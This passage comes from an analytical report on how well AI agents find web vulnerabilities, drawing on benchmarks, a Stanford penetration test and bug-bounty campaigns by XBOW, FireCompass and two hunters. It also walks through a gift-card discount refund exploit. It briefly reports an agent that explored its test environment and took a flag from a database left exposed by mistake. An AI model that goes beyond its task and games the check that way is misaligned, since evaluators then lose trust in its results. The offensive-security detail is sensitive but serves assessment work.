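| CVE-Bench 2.1, plain agent on Kimi-K2.5 | 37.5% | 20% | 53% |
| CVE-Bench 2.1, CyberEvolver on Kimi-K2.5 | 45% | 37.5% | 83% |
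| CVE-Bench 2.1, T-Agent on Kimi-K2.5 | 37.5% | 35% | 93% |

The shares in the last column are rough. In both benchmarks, an agent without a description can pass by finding a different flaw from the one described, which inflates its unaided score. Forty flaws is also a small sample, so one extra success adds 2.5 percentage points. But the other three models in Fan and colleagues' test show a similar pattern. Across all four models, the plain agent's unaided score was 53% to 58% of its score with descriptions, compared with 69% to 100% for CyberEvolver and 62% to 100% for T-Agent.

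So better scaffolds helped most with the search. This is some of the best evidence for using a planner like HPTSA's. However, T-Agent ran with its own default settings, while the single agents were limited to 30 steps per attempt, so T-Agent may have done more work.

Trying again helped much less. Going from one attempt to 16 raised the plain agent's score by at least 10 points when it had a description, but by at most about four points when it didn't. An agent that knows what to attack often fails because of a small mistake that another attempt can correct, while one that doesn't know tends to look in the same wrong places each time. Giving the agent different starting files, as Carlini did, is one way around this.

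The gap is especially large for web flaws because many of them are trivial to exploit. Once someone has noticed that the shop doesn't check who owns an order, the attack only requires changing a number. The hard part is picking that page and that check out of hundreds. In other software, exploiting a flaw can be harder than finding it. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on browsers and other hardened programs for several days at a time, the model found credible memory errors but never turned one into a complete attack. OpenAI says in its safety report on the model that the main bottleneck was judging which leads deserved more work and converting crashes into something an attacker could control. An agent's skill at exploiting browser flaws is therefore a poor guide to its skill at finding flaws in web applications.

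### Searching an application with no hint

Wiz Research and Irregular repeated their test with less direction, asking the agents to find vulnerabilities anywhere on the domain that hosted all the practice sites. The agents usually found several of the hidden flags, the pieces of text that prove a break-in, but no longer all nine. Each flag cost 2 to 2.5 times as much to find as before. The agents jumped from site to site, tested superficial problems and were less likely to follow up a promising lead.

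Some of the missed flaws were simple. One site, modelled on a domain registrar, had a folder of uploaded files open to everyone. A human tester would normally find it in minutes by running a standard tool that tries thousands of common folder names. The agents wrote their own short lists of names, and when a list lacked the right word, they moved on to cryptography and injection attacks. In the one challenge that no model solved, the password was in the history of a public code repository, and the agents never looked outside the company's website.

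Wiz Research and Irregular also describe a real investigation at one of Wiz's customers. An alert showed that somebody had misused a server whose public address displayed only a blank error page. The researchers gave an agent three folders that an earlier scan had found there. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour, nearly all on those folders, and found nothing. A human investigator then repeated the scan with a list of names almost six times as long, found an exposed management page, and got in with its default password after about five minutes.

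The investigator had the advantage of watching the agent fail first. The agent might also have done better without the three folders, since it seems to have limited its search to them. But bounty hunters will often give an agent partial results like these.

### A tester's trial of GPT-5

Individual testers have had worse experiences than the companies' figures suggest. A web application tester who writes as strayvoltage tried GPT-5 with Strix, an open-source hacking agent, after hearing that XBOW had topped a HackerOne leaderboard. Strix found one vulnerability after two and a half days and $7.89 of model use (strayvoltage, 2025, *GPT-5 is not a good web application tester in 2025*).

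The trial had three parts:

- On a practice site with an easy XSS flaw and a password form that didn't ask for the old password, Strix found nothing.
- On a page with a single line of code, which repeated whatever name a visitor supplied, it looked for other pages and gave up. After strayvoltage told it which input to test, it found the XSS flaw, then spent about a million tokens confirming it.
- On a deliberately vulnerable practice service with full documentation, it never got much past the documentation.

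An ordinary commercial scanner also missed the unnamed input on the one-line page, but once it had the name, it confirmed the flaw in less than a second.

Three small targets can't show how good GPT-5 was in general. The tester often stopped Strix when it had appeared stuck for 40 minutes, couldn't rule out limits on the OpenAI account, and admitted to being biased because successful tools could put testers out of work. GPT-5 did far better in the study by Dhakal and colleagues, where plain Codex used it to solve about two-thirds of XBOW's 104 applications. Strix or its setup therefore probably caused at least part of the failure. But a bounty hunter who installs such a tool and follows the instructions may have the same problem, so the trial is still useful evidence of how the tools worked for ordinary users in 2025.

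### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

The largest comparison with people, reported in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, took place on a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Researchers at Stanford and two other institutions paid ten professionals $2,000 each to test the network, then ran ARTEMIS and several other agents on it. Each professional had about ten hours, and the researchers counted only ARTEMIS's first ten hours.

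The better version of ARTEMIS used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Nine of its 11 findings were valid, and it came second with 95.2 points. The winner had 13 valid findings and 111.4 points. A version that ran entirely on GPT-5 also submitted 11 findings, but only six were valid, and it outscored five of the ten people. Codex, also with GPT-5, stopped after less than 20 minutes and outscored two of the people.

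Points in this study combined severity with technical difficulty, so the ranking doesn't show what share of the flaws ARTEMIS found. The ten professionals found 49 different flaws. ARTEMIS's nine findings could cover at most 18% of those, but even the best individual testers found only 27%. Most of the flaws were found by only one or two people, which fits the Hacker News commenter's comparison of three excellent teams. An agent can therefore outperform nearly every individual tester and still miss most of what a large group of testers finds, such as the group in a bug bounty programme.

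The researchers also checked whether ARTEMIS could have found what it missed. They picked four flaws that people had found and ran the GPT-5 version again, once at each of five levels of hints, for up to two hours. Two of the four were web flaws, an SQL injection and an XSS.

| What the agent was told | Flaws found, out of four |
|---|---|
| Detailed hints | 3 |
| Medium hints | 2 |
| Slight hints | 2 |
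| General information only | 0 |
| Only which machine to test | 1 |

ARTEMIS exploited each of the four flaws at least once. With little or no help, it usually reported something minor on the same machine and moved on. When it had only the machine's name, it found neither of the web flaws. One run per level of help is too few to distinguish neighbouring rows, but the overall result agrees with BountyBench's.

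Some of ARTEMIS's mistakes came from working without a visual interface. It reported that a factory-set password had worked because the server returned a success code, but the server had only sent it back to the login page. Eight of the ten people found a serious flaw in a remote-control tool that they could operate on screen, while ARTEMIS found only minor misconfigurations. But ARTEMIS got into an old server that modern browsers refused to open, after the people had given up on it.

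The network included servers, office machines and embedded devices, and many of the findings had nothing to do with web applications. The study is good evidence about unguided search, but its percentages don't apply to bounty bugs.

### What later models have done

strayvoltage expected the post about GPT-5 to age badly. On tests with known flaws, later models have certainly done much better. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model from early 2026, scored 90% on CVE-Bench without source code, according to the system card that OpenAI published for it. That score comes from the benchmark's first version and covers 34 of the 40 tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the scores for openly available models on version 2.1. In April, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 did slightly better still. It also says that its own security experts consider these flaws relatively straightforward.

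XBOW's internal benchmark measures the share of known flaws that each model misses in vulnerable versions of real applications. In April, XBOW (2026) reported that GPT-5 had missed 40%, Claude Opus 4.6 18% and GPT-5.5 10%. In June, XBOW (2026) added that GPT-5.5 found more flaws without the source code than GPT-5 had found with it. This matters for bounty hunting because most hunters can't see the code.

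Anthropic's Mythos did about as well. XBOW counts a flaw as found only if its system validates an exploit within 80 actions (XBOW, May 2026). *Mythos for Offensive Security*, a summary of XBOW's tests, reports that Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 by that standard without source code, and 55% fewer with it. If Opus 4.6's 18% miss rate applies to the same set of flaws, Mythos missed a little over 10% without the code. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos on web vulnerabilities with the same token budget.

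These are the most relevant recent figures for web applications, but they come from XBOW, which sells the system it tested, and nobody outside the company can check them. They also measure the models together with XBOW's tools and validators, so a hunter who gives GPT-5.5 a browser and a short prompt would probably miss more than 10%. Axios found that the companies testing Mythos-class models consistently got the best results when experienced researchers guided the work and separated real vulnerabilities from noise.

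The best-known results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, concern software other than websites. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 100% on ExploitBench. ThaiCERT (2026), Thailand's national computer security team, describes that test as converting vulnerabilities into attack code, so it measures what agents were already better at. The findings in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* include a memory error in a browser's JavaScript engine and a flaw that let a phone app change text messages it was only allowed to read. Astra had to discover both itself, which is more impressive than exploiting a described flaw, but neither is in a website.

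The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on a wider range of hacking tasks. On its expert-level short tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 71% in five attempts and GPT-5.5 solved 90%, although the margins of error overlap. The institute also tests models on a simulated company network. Breaking into it fully takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take an expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while GPT-5.4 never did. The best model the institute had tested by then succeeded in three of ten.

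These results show that agents can keep working through longer tasks than before. They don't measure web bug hunting, because the simulated attacker starts with access to the network and relies on unpatched software, misconfigurations and reused passwords. It doesn't have to work out, for example, what an online shop should allow its customers to do.

### Which way the tests are biased

Contamination, where a model has read about a flaw during training, may make scores too high. XBOW's 104 applications were new when it tested its own system on them in 2024, so contamination can't explain that 85%. The applications have since become public, and newer models may have seen solutions. The problem is more serious for CVE-Bench, whose flaws have had public descriptions since mid-2024. If a 2026 model remembers a description, the version of the test that withholds it only measures whether the model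 can exploit a flaw it already knows about. This could explain some of the rise from 13% to 90%, though XBOW's internal results suggest that much of the improvement is real.

Contamination matters less for BountyBench's original results. Of the $9,700 that agents earned on the Detect task, $7,920 came from flaws made public after the model's training data ended. Anyone who tests a 2026 model on the same 40 flaws will have to be more careful, because its training data may include them.

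Planted flags also raise scores. A flag means that the site has a flaw, that the agent hasn't succeeded until it has the text, and that it can stop once it does. Wiz Research and Irregular found that without this signal, agents reported more false positives and exaggerated unimportant findings. ARTEMIS had no flag on the university network, and it sometimes submitted a minor flaw and moved on before finding the serious one nearby. CyberEvolver depends on the signal even more, since it keeps rewriting itself until the benchmark confirms success.

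An agent can also capture a flag without exploiting the intended vulnerability. In tests by Wiz Research and Irregular, an agent explored the test environment itself after its other attempts failed, found a database the researchers had left exposed by mistake, and took the flag from there. Unless researchers read the logs, they will count a result like this as a solved web challenge.

Most tests have no working defences, which again favours the agents. A commercial site might block a visitor who makes 500 strange requests in an hour, even if its owner runs a bounty programme, but a practice site doesn't. The UK institute's simulated network also lacks defensive tools. The university's IT staff knew about the study and approved suspicious actions they would normally have stopped. This helped the human testers as well, so it affects the agents' absolute results more than their rank.

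Other features of the tests make scores too low. BountyBench gives little credit for a real flaw that isn't on its list, and CVE-Bench gives none for a flaw that doesn't lead to one of its eight results. Scores also fall when models refuse tasks, as Codex with o3 did 14.1% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' test. MAPTA found nothing on the university network because its model refused the whole task. Limits on tokens or steps can also lower scores. The UK institute found that models were still improving when they reached its limit of 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated networks, whereas CVE-Bench's first agents had to stop after 30 steps.

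Many of the tests also stop at the first success. Suzanne Ciccone of XBOW points out that defenders want to know about as many ways in as possible, even though an attacker needs only one. An agent that finds one flaw on each of 100 sites gets a perfect score in such a test, even if every site has 20 more that hunters would have reported.

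## What agents have found on live bounty programmes

On a live bounty programme, nobody knows how many flaws an agent has missed, but the company that owns the system decides whether each reported flaw is real. XBOW published such decisions in 2025. The security company FireCompass did so in 2026, as did Thacker and a partner. All of them chose what to publish and have a commercial interest in agents.

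### XBOW's campaign on HackerOne

XBOW tested its agents on practice applications and on open-source software whose code they could read, then moved to HackerOne to test them from the outside on companies' live systems. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes the campaign, which took the company to first place on the US leaderboard in June 2025.

HackerOne's programmes covered hundreds of thousands of possible targets, too many for a start-up to test. XBOW used language models and some manual work to extract each programme's scope from its rules, then scored the sites by features such as login forms and the number of pages an agent could reach. It also compared page text and screenshots to group near-identical sites, so that the agents wouldn't keep repeating the same tests. There were a few mishaps, such as when one programme removed XBOW because its rules banned automatic scanners.

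XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports. When it published the results, programmes had resolved 130 and triaged another 303, whose flaws they had acknowledged but not fixed. They had closed 208 as duplicates and 209 as informative. Another 36 were not applicable, most of which XBOW's staff had withdrawn, and 158 were new or awaiting a decision.

These figures contradict XBOW's claim, in the same post, that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real and actionable issue. The owners had accepted about 41% of submissions. Adding duplicates, which normally describe real flaws too, brings the share to about 60%. XBOW explains that some of the reports marked informative went to programmes that exclude flaws in other companies' products, or whole classes of flaw such as cache poisoning.

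Over the last 90 days of the campaign, 54 of XBOW's reports were rated critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. A third were high or critical, slightly more than the historical norm of 26% to 28% that HackerOne (2026) gives. But these ratings cover 885 reports, and programmes had accepted only 433 in the whole campaign and closed 208 as duplicates. At least 244 of the rated reports were therefore unconfirmed, and XBOW doesn't give their severity separately.

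One of XBOW's finds was a previously unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, Palo Alto Networks' remote-access software, that affected more than 2,000 machines. Many companies run GlobalProtect, so a single flaw in it can lead to valid reports at several of them. XBOW doesn't say how many of its reports came from GlobalProtect, but it may have found fewer distinct flaws than its total number of reports suggests.

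XBOW then took first place worldwide for the second quarter of 2025 and stopped competing. In *XBOW on HackerOne*, Waisman (2025), the company's head of security, explained that XBOW had wanted to know whether an autonomous hacker could match a human one and now had its answer. He thought the agents would do more good if customers ran them on software before releasing it. XBOW would still use HackerOne to test experimental features.

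Money may also have played a part. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, de Moor said that the agents had so far earned less in bounties than they cost to run.

### The objections to XBOW's ranking

In early 2026 a critic who was building a competing company argued that XBOW's announcement had misled people outside the security industry. XBOW doesn't seem to have answered him directly, but its staff had responded to some of the same complaints when the ranking first appeared.

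The critic pointed out that XBOW led in reputation, not earnings. Its HackerOne profile showed less than $40,000 in bounties since February 2024. De Moor had told CyberScoop that many payments were still to come, but the critic checked again months later, when most of them should have arrived. The critic called the sum impressive for a hobbyist but well below what professional hunters make. So XBOW hadn't shown that its agents could earn a professional hunter's living, although it had never claimed to lead in earnings. The low total also doesn't prove the bugs were trivial, because a disclosure programme pays nothing even for a critical flaw.

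XBOW says that most of the 303 triaged reports involved disclosure programmes, which supports the objection that most of the programmes were unpaid. In a Hacker News discussion mirrored by frontpage, Sytten, who co-founded a company that makes tools for manual testing, said that unpaid programmes have plenty of easy bugs left because people who hunt for a living can't spend their days on them. XBOW's results are therefore weaker evidence about the bugs that earn bounties, which are on systems that more people have searched.

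The critic also cited a colleague's count, based on the leaderboard's categories, that put XSS at about 90% of XBOW's score. Outsiders can't check this because most of the reports are private, but HackerOne's own data suggest something similar. Williams reports in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* that "hackbots", HackerOne's word for autonomous agents, submitted more than 1,100 reports in the year to June 2025. Nearly half were valid, and 78% of the valid ones were XSS. Most of the 1,100 reports probably came from XBOW's campaign.

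On Hacker News, an XBOW employee who posts as moyix replied to the same complaint by saying that XSS is a common vulnerability. He was almost certainly Dolan-Gavitt, since he invited readers to his coming Black Hat talk on avoiding false positives. XSS is common, but it made up only about 16% of HackerOne's valid reports that year, so a better explanation is that XBOW's validators can confirm it more easily than most other flaws. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the bugs such agents find vary a lot in impact but are all fairly easy to test for and to confirm with a program. Bugcrowd sells access to human hunters, but Ellis's claim is consistent with Dolan-Gavitt's own list of what a machine can check on a stranger's site.

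The XSS objection is serious if someone cites XBOW's ranking as proof that agents had matched human bug hunters across all classes of vulnerability by 2025, but the XSS flaws are still real.

The critic's last complaint was about human involvement. XBOW says that its findings were fully automated and that its security team reviewed them before submission only because HackerOne's policy required it. De Moor told CyberScoop that people choose the target, sometimes supply logins, and check the findings at the end. Engineers also adjust the system if a task takes it more than 100 attempts. He said the false positive rate was between 0% and 10%, depending on the class of flaw.

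If de Moor is right, the reviewers had few findings to reject. But a commenter on Hacker News asked how many findings the staff reviewed to produce about 1,000 reports, and moyix didn't answer. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the agent was nearly always right or a good researcher picked the real bugs from its long list of suspicions. Another commenter looked up results for individual companies and found that 22 of 24 closed reports were valid at Disney, but only three of 43 at AT&T. In reply, moyix blamed duplicates and the programmes' differing rules.

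XBOW's campaign was small compared with the work of human researchers, even though it reached the top of a leaderboard. HackerOne counted just over 560 valid reports from all autonomous agents that year, less than 1% of the roughly 84,900 on the whole platform.

### Thacker and JD's hackbot

Thacker built an agent system in early 2026 with JD, a full-time cardiologist who hacks under the name xssdoctor. Both had spent the previous year writing instructions for Claude Code. Thacker's were mostly for searching widely across a company's servers, while JD's were for studying one application's code in depth. They wanted a single system that did both continuously.

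Thacker and JD had a prototype running within three hours. By the next morning it had used a quarter of their tokens and filled a dashboard with reports, most of which proved wrong as soon as they read them. One supposedly critical flaw was nonsense. When they watched the system in real time, they saw that the same instructions had worked well on their own computers because they had constantly steered the agents there, without thinking of it as work. They had noticed when an agent got distracted, told it to retry a request, or sent it to a more interesting part of the site.

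On its own, the agent gave up on a target after about 20 minutes. The pair then ran it in a loop where each result led to new tasks, and it began to spend hours on anything suspicious. Sometimes a later run confirmed a flaw that an earlier one had dismissed. But the agent was just as persistent on sites with almost nothing to attack, so the pair added an orchestrator, a second agent that watched the first and decided whether to spend more time on the target.

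About 80% of the findings were still false. The pair added a validator whose only task was to disprove the other agents' findings, and that share fell to about 60%. The validator was a language model making a judgement, so it was much weaker than the fixed checks XBOW uses for XSS.

The agents used more tokens on logging in than on any other problem, at one point 80% of their total, and most of what they found without accounts was duplicate or informative. Once the pair solved this, the agents began to find critical vulnerabilities. The pair say that staying logged in improved the quality of the findings more than a smarter model or better instructions did. PentesterLab (2026) similarly concludes from their write-up that most of the work needed to make a model a useful security researcher is in the systems around it.

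But JD also says that Claude 4.6 "changed everything". Agents had already sped up the pair's own hacking, and with Claude 4.6 the agents began to find bugs independently. The comparison with a smarter model therefore applies to a system that already had a very good model. The pair also give no figures for the weeks before and after they solved the login problem.

### How much the hunters contributed

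The project led to 126 reports in about five months. Of these, 49 were rated critical, 39 high, 31 medium and three low, and four were unrated. Programmes had accepted or were still reviewing 77, had closed 35 as duplicates, and had rejected 14 as informative or not applicable. Thacker and JD count both the 77 and the 35 duplicates as real findings, or 89% of the total. They call this amazing for a system that two people can point at a target and leave alone.

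But they also say that about 60% of the system's findings were false even after validation, so most of the false ones must have been removed before reports went to the programmes.

If 60% of findings were false throughout the five months and the pair filed every real one, the 112 reports they count as real would have come from 280 findings, 168 of them false. The programmes rejected only 14 reports, so the pair would have discarded the other 154 false findings, or 92%. If the system improved and its false positive rate averaged only 30%, there would have been 48 false findings, and the pair would still have discarded 34, or about 70%.

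These estimates are rough, because a report that a programme closes as informative may describe real behaviour, and some of the reports still in review will probably fail. But on any plausible assumptions, much of the gap between 40% and 89% came from two experienced hunters deciding what to file. The 89% therefore measures the hunters and their agents together, and a beginner with the same software would have to judge the same list without their experience.

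The hunters also helped search. Their most elaborate find gave them control of a system that Google uses to manage its partner companies. It started from a credential that Thacker had collected during earlier research on Google, and later steps included registering a web domain and opening new accounts. Claude Code found the step that gave an ordinary partner's administrator power over every partner. Thacker credits the find jointly to Claude Code, JD and himself.

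The pair may also have assigned some of the severity ratings themselves. At least two of the reports they list as critical were still marked "new", so the programme might not yet have rated them.

### The kinds of bug they found

Thacker and JD describe 51 of their findings individually. The table sorts them by main cause, although several could fit in more than one row.

| Main cause | Findings | High or critical |
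|---|---|---|
| Data or functions open to anyone without a login | 16 | 13 |
| IDOR | 11 | 7 |
| Other failures to check what a user may do | 9 | 6 |
| Flaws in login, sessions or delegated access | 5 | 4 |
| XSS | 3 | 2 |
| SSRF | 2 | 2 |
| Secret keys left in public code | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 3 | 1 |
| All | 51 | 36 |

The top three rows, all forms of broken access control, account for 36 of the 51 findings, while XSS accounts for three. XBOW's results a year earlier were almost the reverse, so agents are no longer limited to XSS, at least when skilled people run them.

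The 51 bugs described aren't a random sample of the 126. About the same share were of high or critical severity (71%, compared with 70% overall), but only eight (16%) were duplicates, compared with 28% overall. The pair may have preferred to describe bugs that they were the first to report.

The table only partly supports their argument that agents could have reached almost none of the IDORs and other access-control flaws without logging in. The argument is probably right for most of the second and third rows, but the largest group, which includes nine of the 23 critical findings, consists of things that anybody could open without an account. In one case, a payment service let any visitor read, change or delete records in a database of 4.5 million charges, and the report earned $5,000.

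Thacker and JD don't label any of the 51 as a business logic flaw, but two come close. A bank's concierge service let customers name someone else to receive copies of their bookings, if that person consented. One flaw let customers record the consent on that person's behalf, and the other let them change the person's email address afterwards. Both were missing checks that an agent could find by trying steps out of order.

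The pair list bounties for 11 of the findings, totalling $38,326. That excludes their largest bounty, $15,000 for a flaw that let them take over an account with one click, so they earned at least $53,000 in about five months. This is more than XBOW's profile showed for about two years. But the pair don't publish their total spending or put a price on their own time, so outsiders can't check Thacker's claim that such a system now earns more than it costs.

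Thacker also reports that another company's agent, FUZZ E, made three findings in one overnight run on targets its makers let him choose. Two, in a widely used web framework and an open-source shop platform, earned $9,580, and the third was a duplicate. That is impressive for one night, but Thacker doesn't say how many other overnight runs found nothing.

### FireCompass at $5,000 a month

FireCompass ran its agents on HackerOne from April to July 2026. According to FireCompass (2026), the agents reached "the world's top three" on a budget of about $5,000 a month, less than a junior tester's salary.

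The rankings behind that claim are much narrower. On 17 July, FireCompass was third on the US board for the previous quarter when the board was filtered to businesses testing web applications. It was also second for reputation from critical findings, ahead of XBOW, and first among newcomers, but both of those rankings covered a quarter that was only 17 days old.

FireCompass also describes the $5,000 monthly budget in two ways. Its blog post says the money covers cloud and AI computing, while FireCompass' *AI Pentest Agent Reaches HackerOne's Top 3 on a $5,000-a-Month Budget* (2026) says it includes human oversight. The difference matters a lot because a person checked every finding before submission, and the company paid for one review shift a day. A full-time American security reviewer would normally cost more than $5,000 a month, even before computing costs.

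FireCompass deserves credit for publishing its outcomes in full. They look less impressive than its rankings.

| | XBOW, to June 2025 | Thacker and JD, first half of 2026 | FireCompass, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Nearly 1,060 | 126 | 150 |
| Accepted | 433 | 77, including some in review | 19 |
| Duplicates | 208 | 35 | 58 |
| Informative or not applicable | 245 | 14 | 55 |
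| Undecided | 158 | Counted as accepted | 18 |
| Duplicates as a share of real flaws | 32% | At least 31% | 75% |

At $5,000 a month, FireCompass spent about $790 on each of the 19 accepted reports. That is less than HackerOne's average bounty of $1,090, so the bounties might have covered the cost if every accepted report had earned the average. FireCompass doesn't say what the reports earned.

FireCompass blames its many duplicates on slow human review, and says that rivals filed the same bugs minutes or hours before its own reports were checked. More reviewers would probably have helped, but some of the bugs may have been reported much earlier. HackerOne says that the number of valid reports awaiting a fix grew by 131% between 2024 and 2026, and an agent that finds one of these unfixed bugs will file a duplicate however quickly it works. FireCompass also says it tested newly added systems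 first to avoid duplicates, yet three-quarters of its real findings were duplicates. This suggests that its agents mostly found the same bugs as other hunters and agents.

The agents' mix of bug classes was closer to Thacker and JD's than to XBOW's. The most common labels were information disclosure (25), misconfiguration (19), improper access control (18), IDOR (17) and improper authentication (16). There were only six reports of reflected XSS and five of business logic errors. These are counts of reports filed, and FireCompass doesn't say which ones the programmes accepted.

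The programmes also had to spend time assessing reports. Elastic (2026), a software company with a programme on HackerOne, says that a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. At that rate, FireCompass's 150 reports would have taken 75 to 150 hours to assess, or roughly four to eight hours for each accepted report.

### How many reports involve AI

Platforms can't easily count the reports that agents produced. HackerOne's figure of about 560 valid hackbot reports is from 2025, and the page for its 2026 report doesn't update it. Sprague told Help Net Security that she couldn't give a reliable split between human and AI reports, because a person, a model or both may have written any given report, and many good ones now involve AI.

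Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) has the best figures on how AI use in bounty reports has changed over time. Wordfence sells security for WordPress, the software behind many websites, and pays bounties for flaws in it. In late November 2025 it began asking researchers whether they had used AI. In the first full week, 16% of reports involved AI, and by spring 2026 the share was about 66%. Researchers report their own AI use, but Wordfence pays the same either way, so they have no financial reason to lie.

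Wordfence also received 453% more submissions than in October 2025, or about 553 for every 100 it received then. If 66% of those 553 involved AI, about 188 did not, so even reports without declared AI had grown by at least 88%. Some researchers may have used AI without saying so, or the bounties may have attracted more people.

The 66% covers everything from asking a chatbot one question to letting an agent run all night. It also comes from software whose source code is mostly public, which makes AI tools easier to use than on a commercial site. It differs from Bugcrowd's figure that 82% of hackers use AI in their work, up from 64% in 2023, which is a share of people, some of whom use AI mainly to learn or to analyse data.

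Changes in submission volume are a cruder guide to what has happened elsewhere. Lee says HackerOne received 130% more submissions in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. HackerOne had counted more than 1,100 hackbot reports well before January 2026, which Lee describes as the end of a human-only era. February is better understood as the month when AI began to dominate the growth in volume.

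According to Kommersant, hunters on the Russian platform Standoff filed 18,400 reports in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. Accepted reports rose by 48% from the same months of 2025, and confirmed high and critical flaws rose by 68%, from 792 to 1,334. On HackerOne, the share of high and critical vulnerabilities had reached 32% by April, above its usual range. If AI were adding only trivial bugs, the share of serious ones should have fallen on both platforms. Part of the rise may come from programmes paying less for minor bugs, which gives hunters a reason to look for serious ones, with or without AI.

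### Who leads and who earns

Sprague told Help Net Security that HackerOne's payouts to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. The number of valid reports seems to have risen too. Dividing each year's rewards by its valid reports gives about $954 for the year to June 2025 and $966 for the year to June 2026, so the average reward hardly changed.

The bug hunter Luke Stephens says the best hunters now spend hundreds or thousands of dollars a month on tokens. His essay is summarised in tl;dr sec's *Autonomous Vulnerability Hunting, GuardDog 3.0, Are Bug Bounties Cooked?*, a newsletter whose author works at OpenAI. Stephens also thinks payouts are falling, because anyone with a subscription to a leading model can now find critical bugs that used to require years of experience. HackerOne's totals don't show such a fall, but an individual hunter can still earn less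 if more people compete for the same money. Stephens worries most that the cost of tokens will shut out talented newcomers from poorer places. Some programmes have stopped paying altogether. Intel, for example, ended cash rewards on the platform Intigriti in September, according to Kommersant.

The leaderboards don't establish whether people or agents now do better. After complaints about XBOW, HackerOne began ranking companies separately from individuals, on the grounds that a funded company with a whole team isn't comparable to one hunter. A company that says it is first on HackerOne may therefore be ahead only of other companies. For example, HACKBOX's *HackerOne Releases Q4 Rankings* (2026) claims that an AI product placed first in the overall rankings for the last quarter of 2025, but doesn't give its number of reports, acceptance rate or earnings.

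In early 2026, XBOW's critic wrote that mostly the same freelancers were at the top as before XBOW's announcement. Many used AI, but he thought they still did most of the hard work themselves, based on their public statements and his own conversations. This may no longer be true, because AI-driven volume began to surge at about that time.

FireCompass's filtered rankings from 17 July, which rank companies by reputation, are among the most recent published. Nobody appears to have published a ranking by earnings from late 2026, so it isn't clear whether any company's agents earn as much as the best individual hunters.

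## The classes of bug that resist automation

About 3% of the reports that FireCompass's agents filed concerned business logic errors, which is slightly more than the class's share of all valid reports on HackerOne. A low count for one class of bug therefore doesn't show that agents are bad at finding it. It is more useful to ask why an agent misses a particular bug, because the reason suggests what would have to change before the agent could find it.

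### Four reasons for missing a bug

An agent, or a person, can miss a bug for at least four reasons:

- Unknown rule: the agent can see what the application allows but can't tell what it should forbid.
- Long search: the agent could recognise the bug, but it gives up, loses track or spoils its own test before it gets there.
- Missing access: the bug is behind an account, a document, a payment or a physical object that the agent doesn't have.
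- Unknown technique: nobody has thought of the attack yet.

More intelligence barely helps with missing access, because an agent without a passport will fail a passport check however capable it is. The problem of unknown rules is partly a lack of information. If a rule exists only in a shop owner's head, a more intelligent agent can make better guesses about it but can't be sure of them. Success in long searches depends on the model, the budget and the scaffold. Inventing an attack seems to depend most on intelligence, though a system can partly compensate with a huge number of trials.

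Researchers can tell the reasons apart by supplying what the agent is missing. The obstacle was access if the agent finds the bug as soon as it has a second account, or not knowing the rule if it finds the bug only after someone states the rule. Many bugs involve more than one of the four reasons.

### A shop that pays out more than it takes in

Suppose an online shop has these rules:

- An order of £100 or more gets £20 off, and the shop spreads the discount over everything in the basket in proportion to price.
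- A customer who returns an item gets back exactly what they paid for it.
- A gift card is worth the amount printed on it and can pay for anything in the shop.

Each rule is sensible, and the software applies it correctly. The refund rule even prevents the obvious trick of buying a coat at a discount and returning it for the full price.

A customer puts a £60 coat and a £40 gift card in her basket. The £100 total gets a 20% discount, so she pays £80, of which £48 is for the coat and £32 for the card. She then returns the coat and gets £48 back. She has spent £32 and holds a card worth £40. She can repeat this to gain another £8.

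| | Money paid in | Money refunded | Gift card held | Goods kept, at full price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the purchase | £80 | £0 | £40 | £60 |
| After the return | £80 | £48 | £40 | £0 |

To find this, a tester has to work out several things that don't appear on any page of the shop. The gift card is an item in the basket, like the coat, but it is also money, so a discount on it is like a discount on banknotes. The £20 was a reward for a £100 order, and the return cancelled most of the order but only part of the reward. The tester must also judge whether the owner would object, since some shops sell £40 gift cards for £32 as a promotion.

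The tester also has to think of trying this combination, because testing each rule separately will reveal nothing wrong. A shop with ten such rules has 120 possible sets of three, and the order of the steps matters too. On a live site, each attempt also means spending real money, posting the coat back and waiting for the refund.

An automatic check that looks at one response at a time will see only successful requests. A useful check has to keep accounts over the whole sequence and raise an alarm when this condition fails:

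refunds + gift cards held + goods kept ≤ money paid in + discounts the owner intended.

After the purchase, both sides equal £100. After the return, the left side is £88. If the owner meant the discount only for orders that stay above £100, the right side is now £80 and the shop has lost £8. If the owner is happy to sell gift cards at 20% off, the right side is £88 and there is no bug. A program can calculate everything else from the order history, but only the owner knows which discounts they intended.

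### Business logic flaws in tests

In the most thorough test of agents on such flaws, *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 132 business logic flaws that open-source projects had disclosed between January 2025 and March 2026. They use the term more broadly than HackerOne does, and include many access-control flaws that depend on an application's own rules. For each flaw, a hidden program checked for the forbidden result, such as a user creating a login token that belongs to someone else. The researchers also removed the software's name and other clues so that agents couldn't simply remember the published flaw.

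Each agent had one attempt at each flaw from outside and one with the source code, with limits of 20 minutes and $5.

| Model | Found from outside | Found with source code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.7% | 26.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 25.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.6% | 21.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.5% | 6.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.5% | 7.6% |

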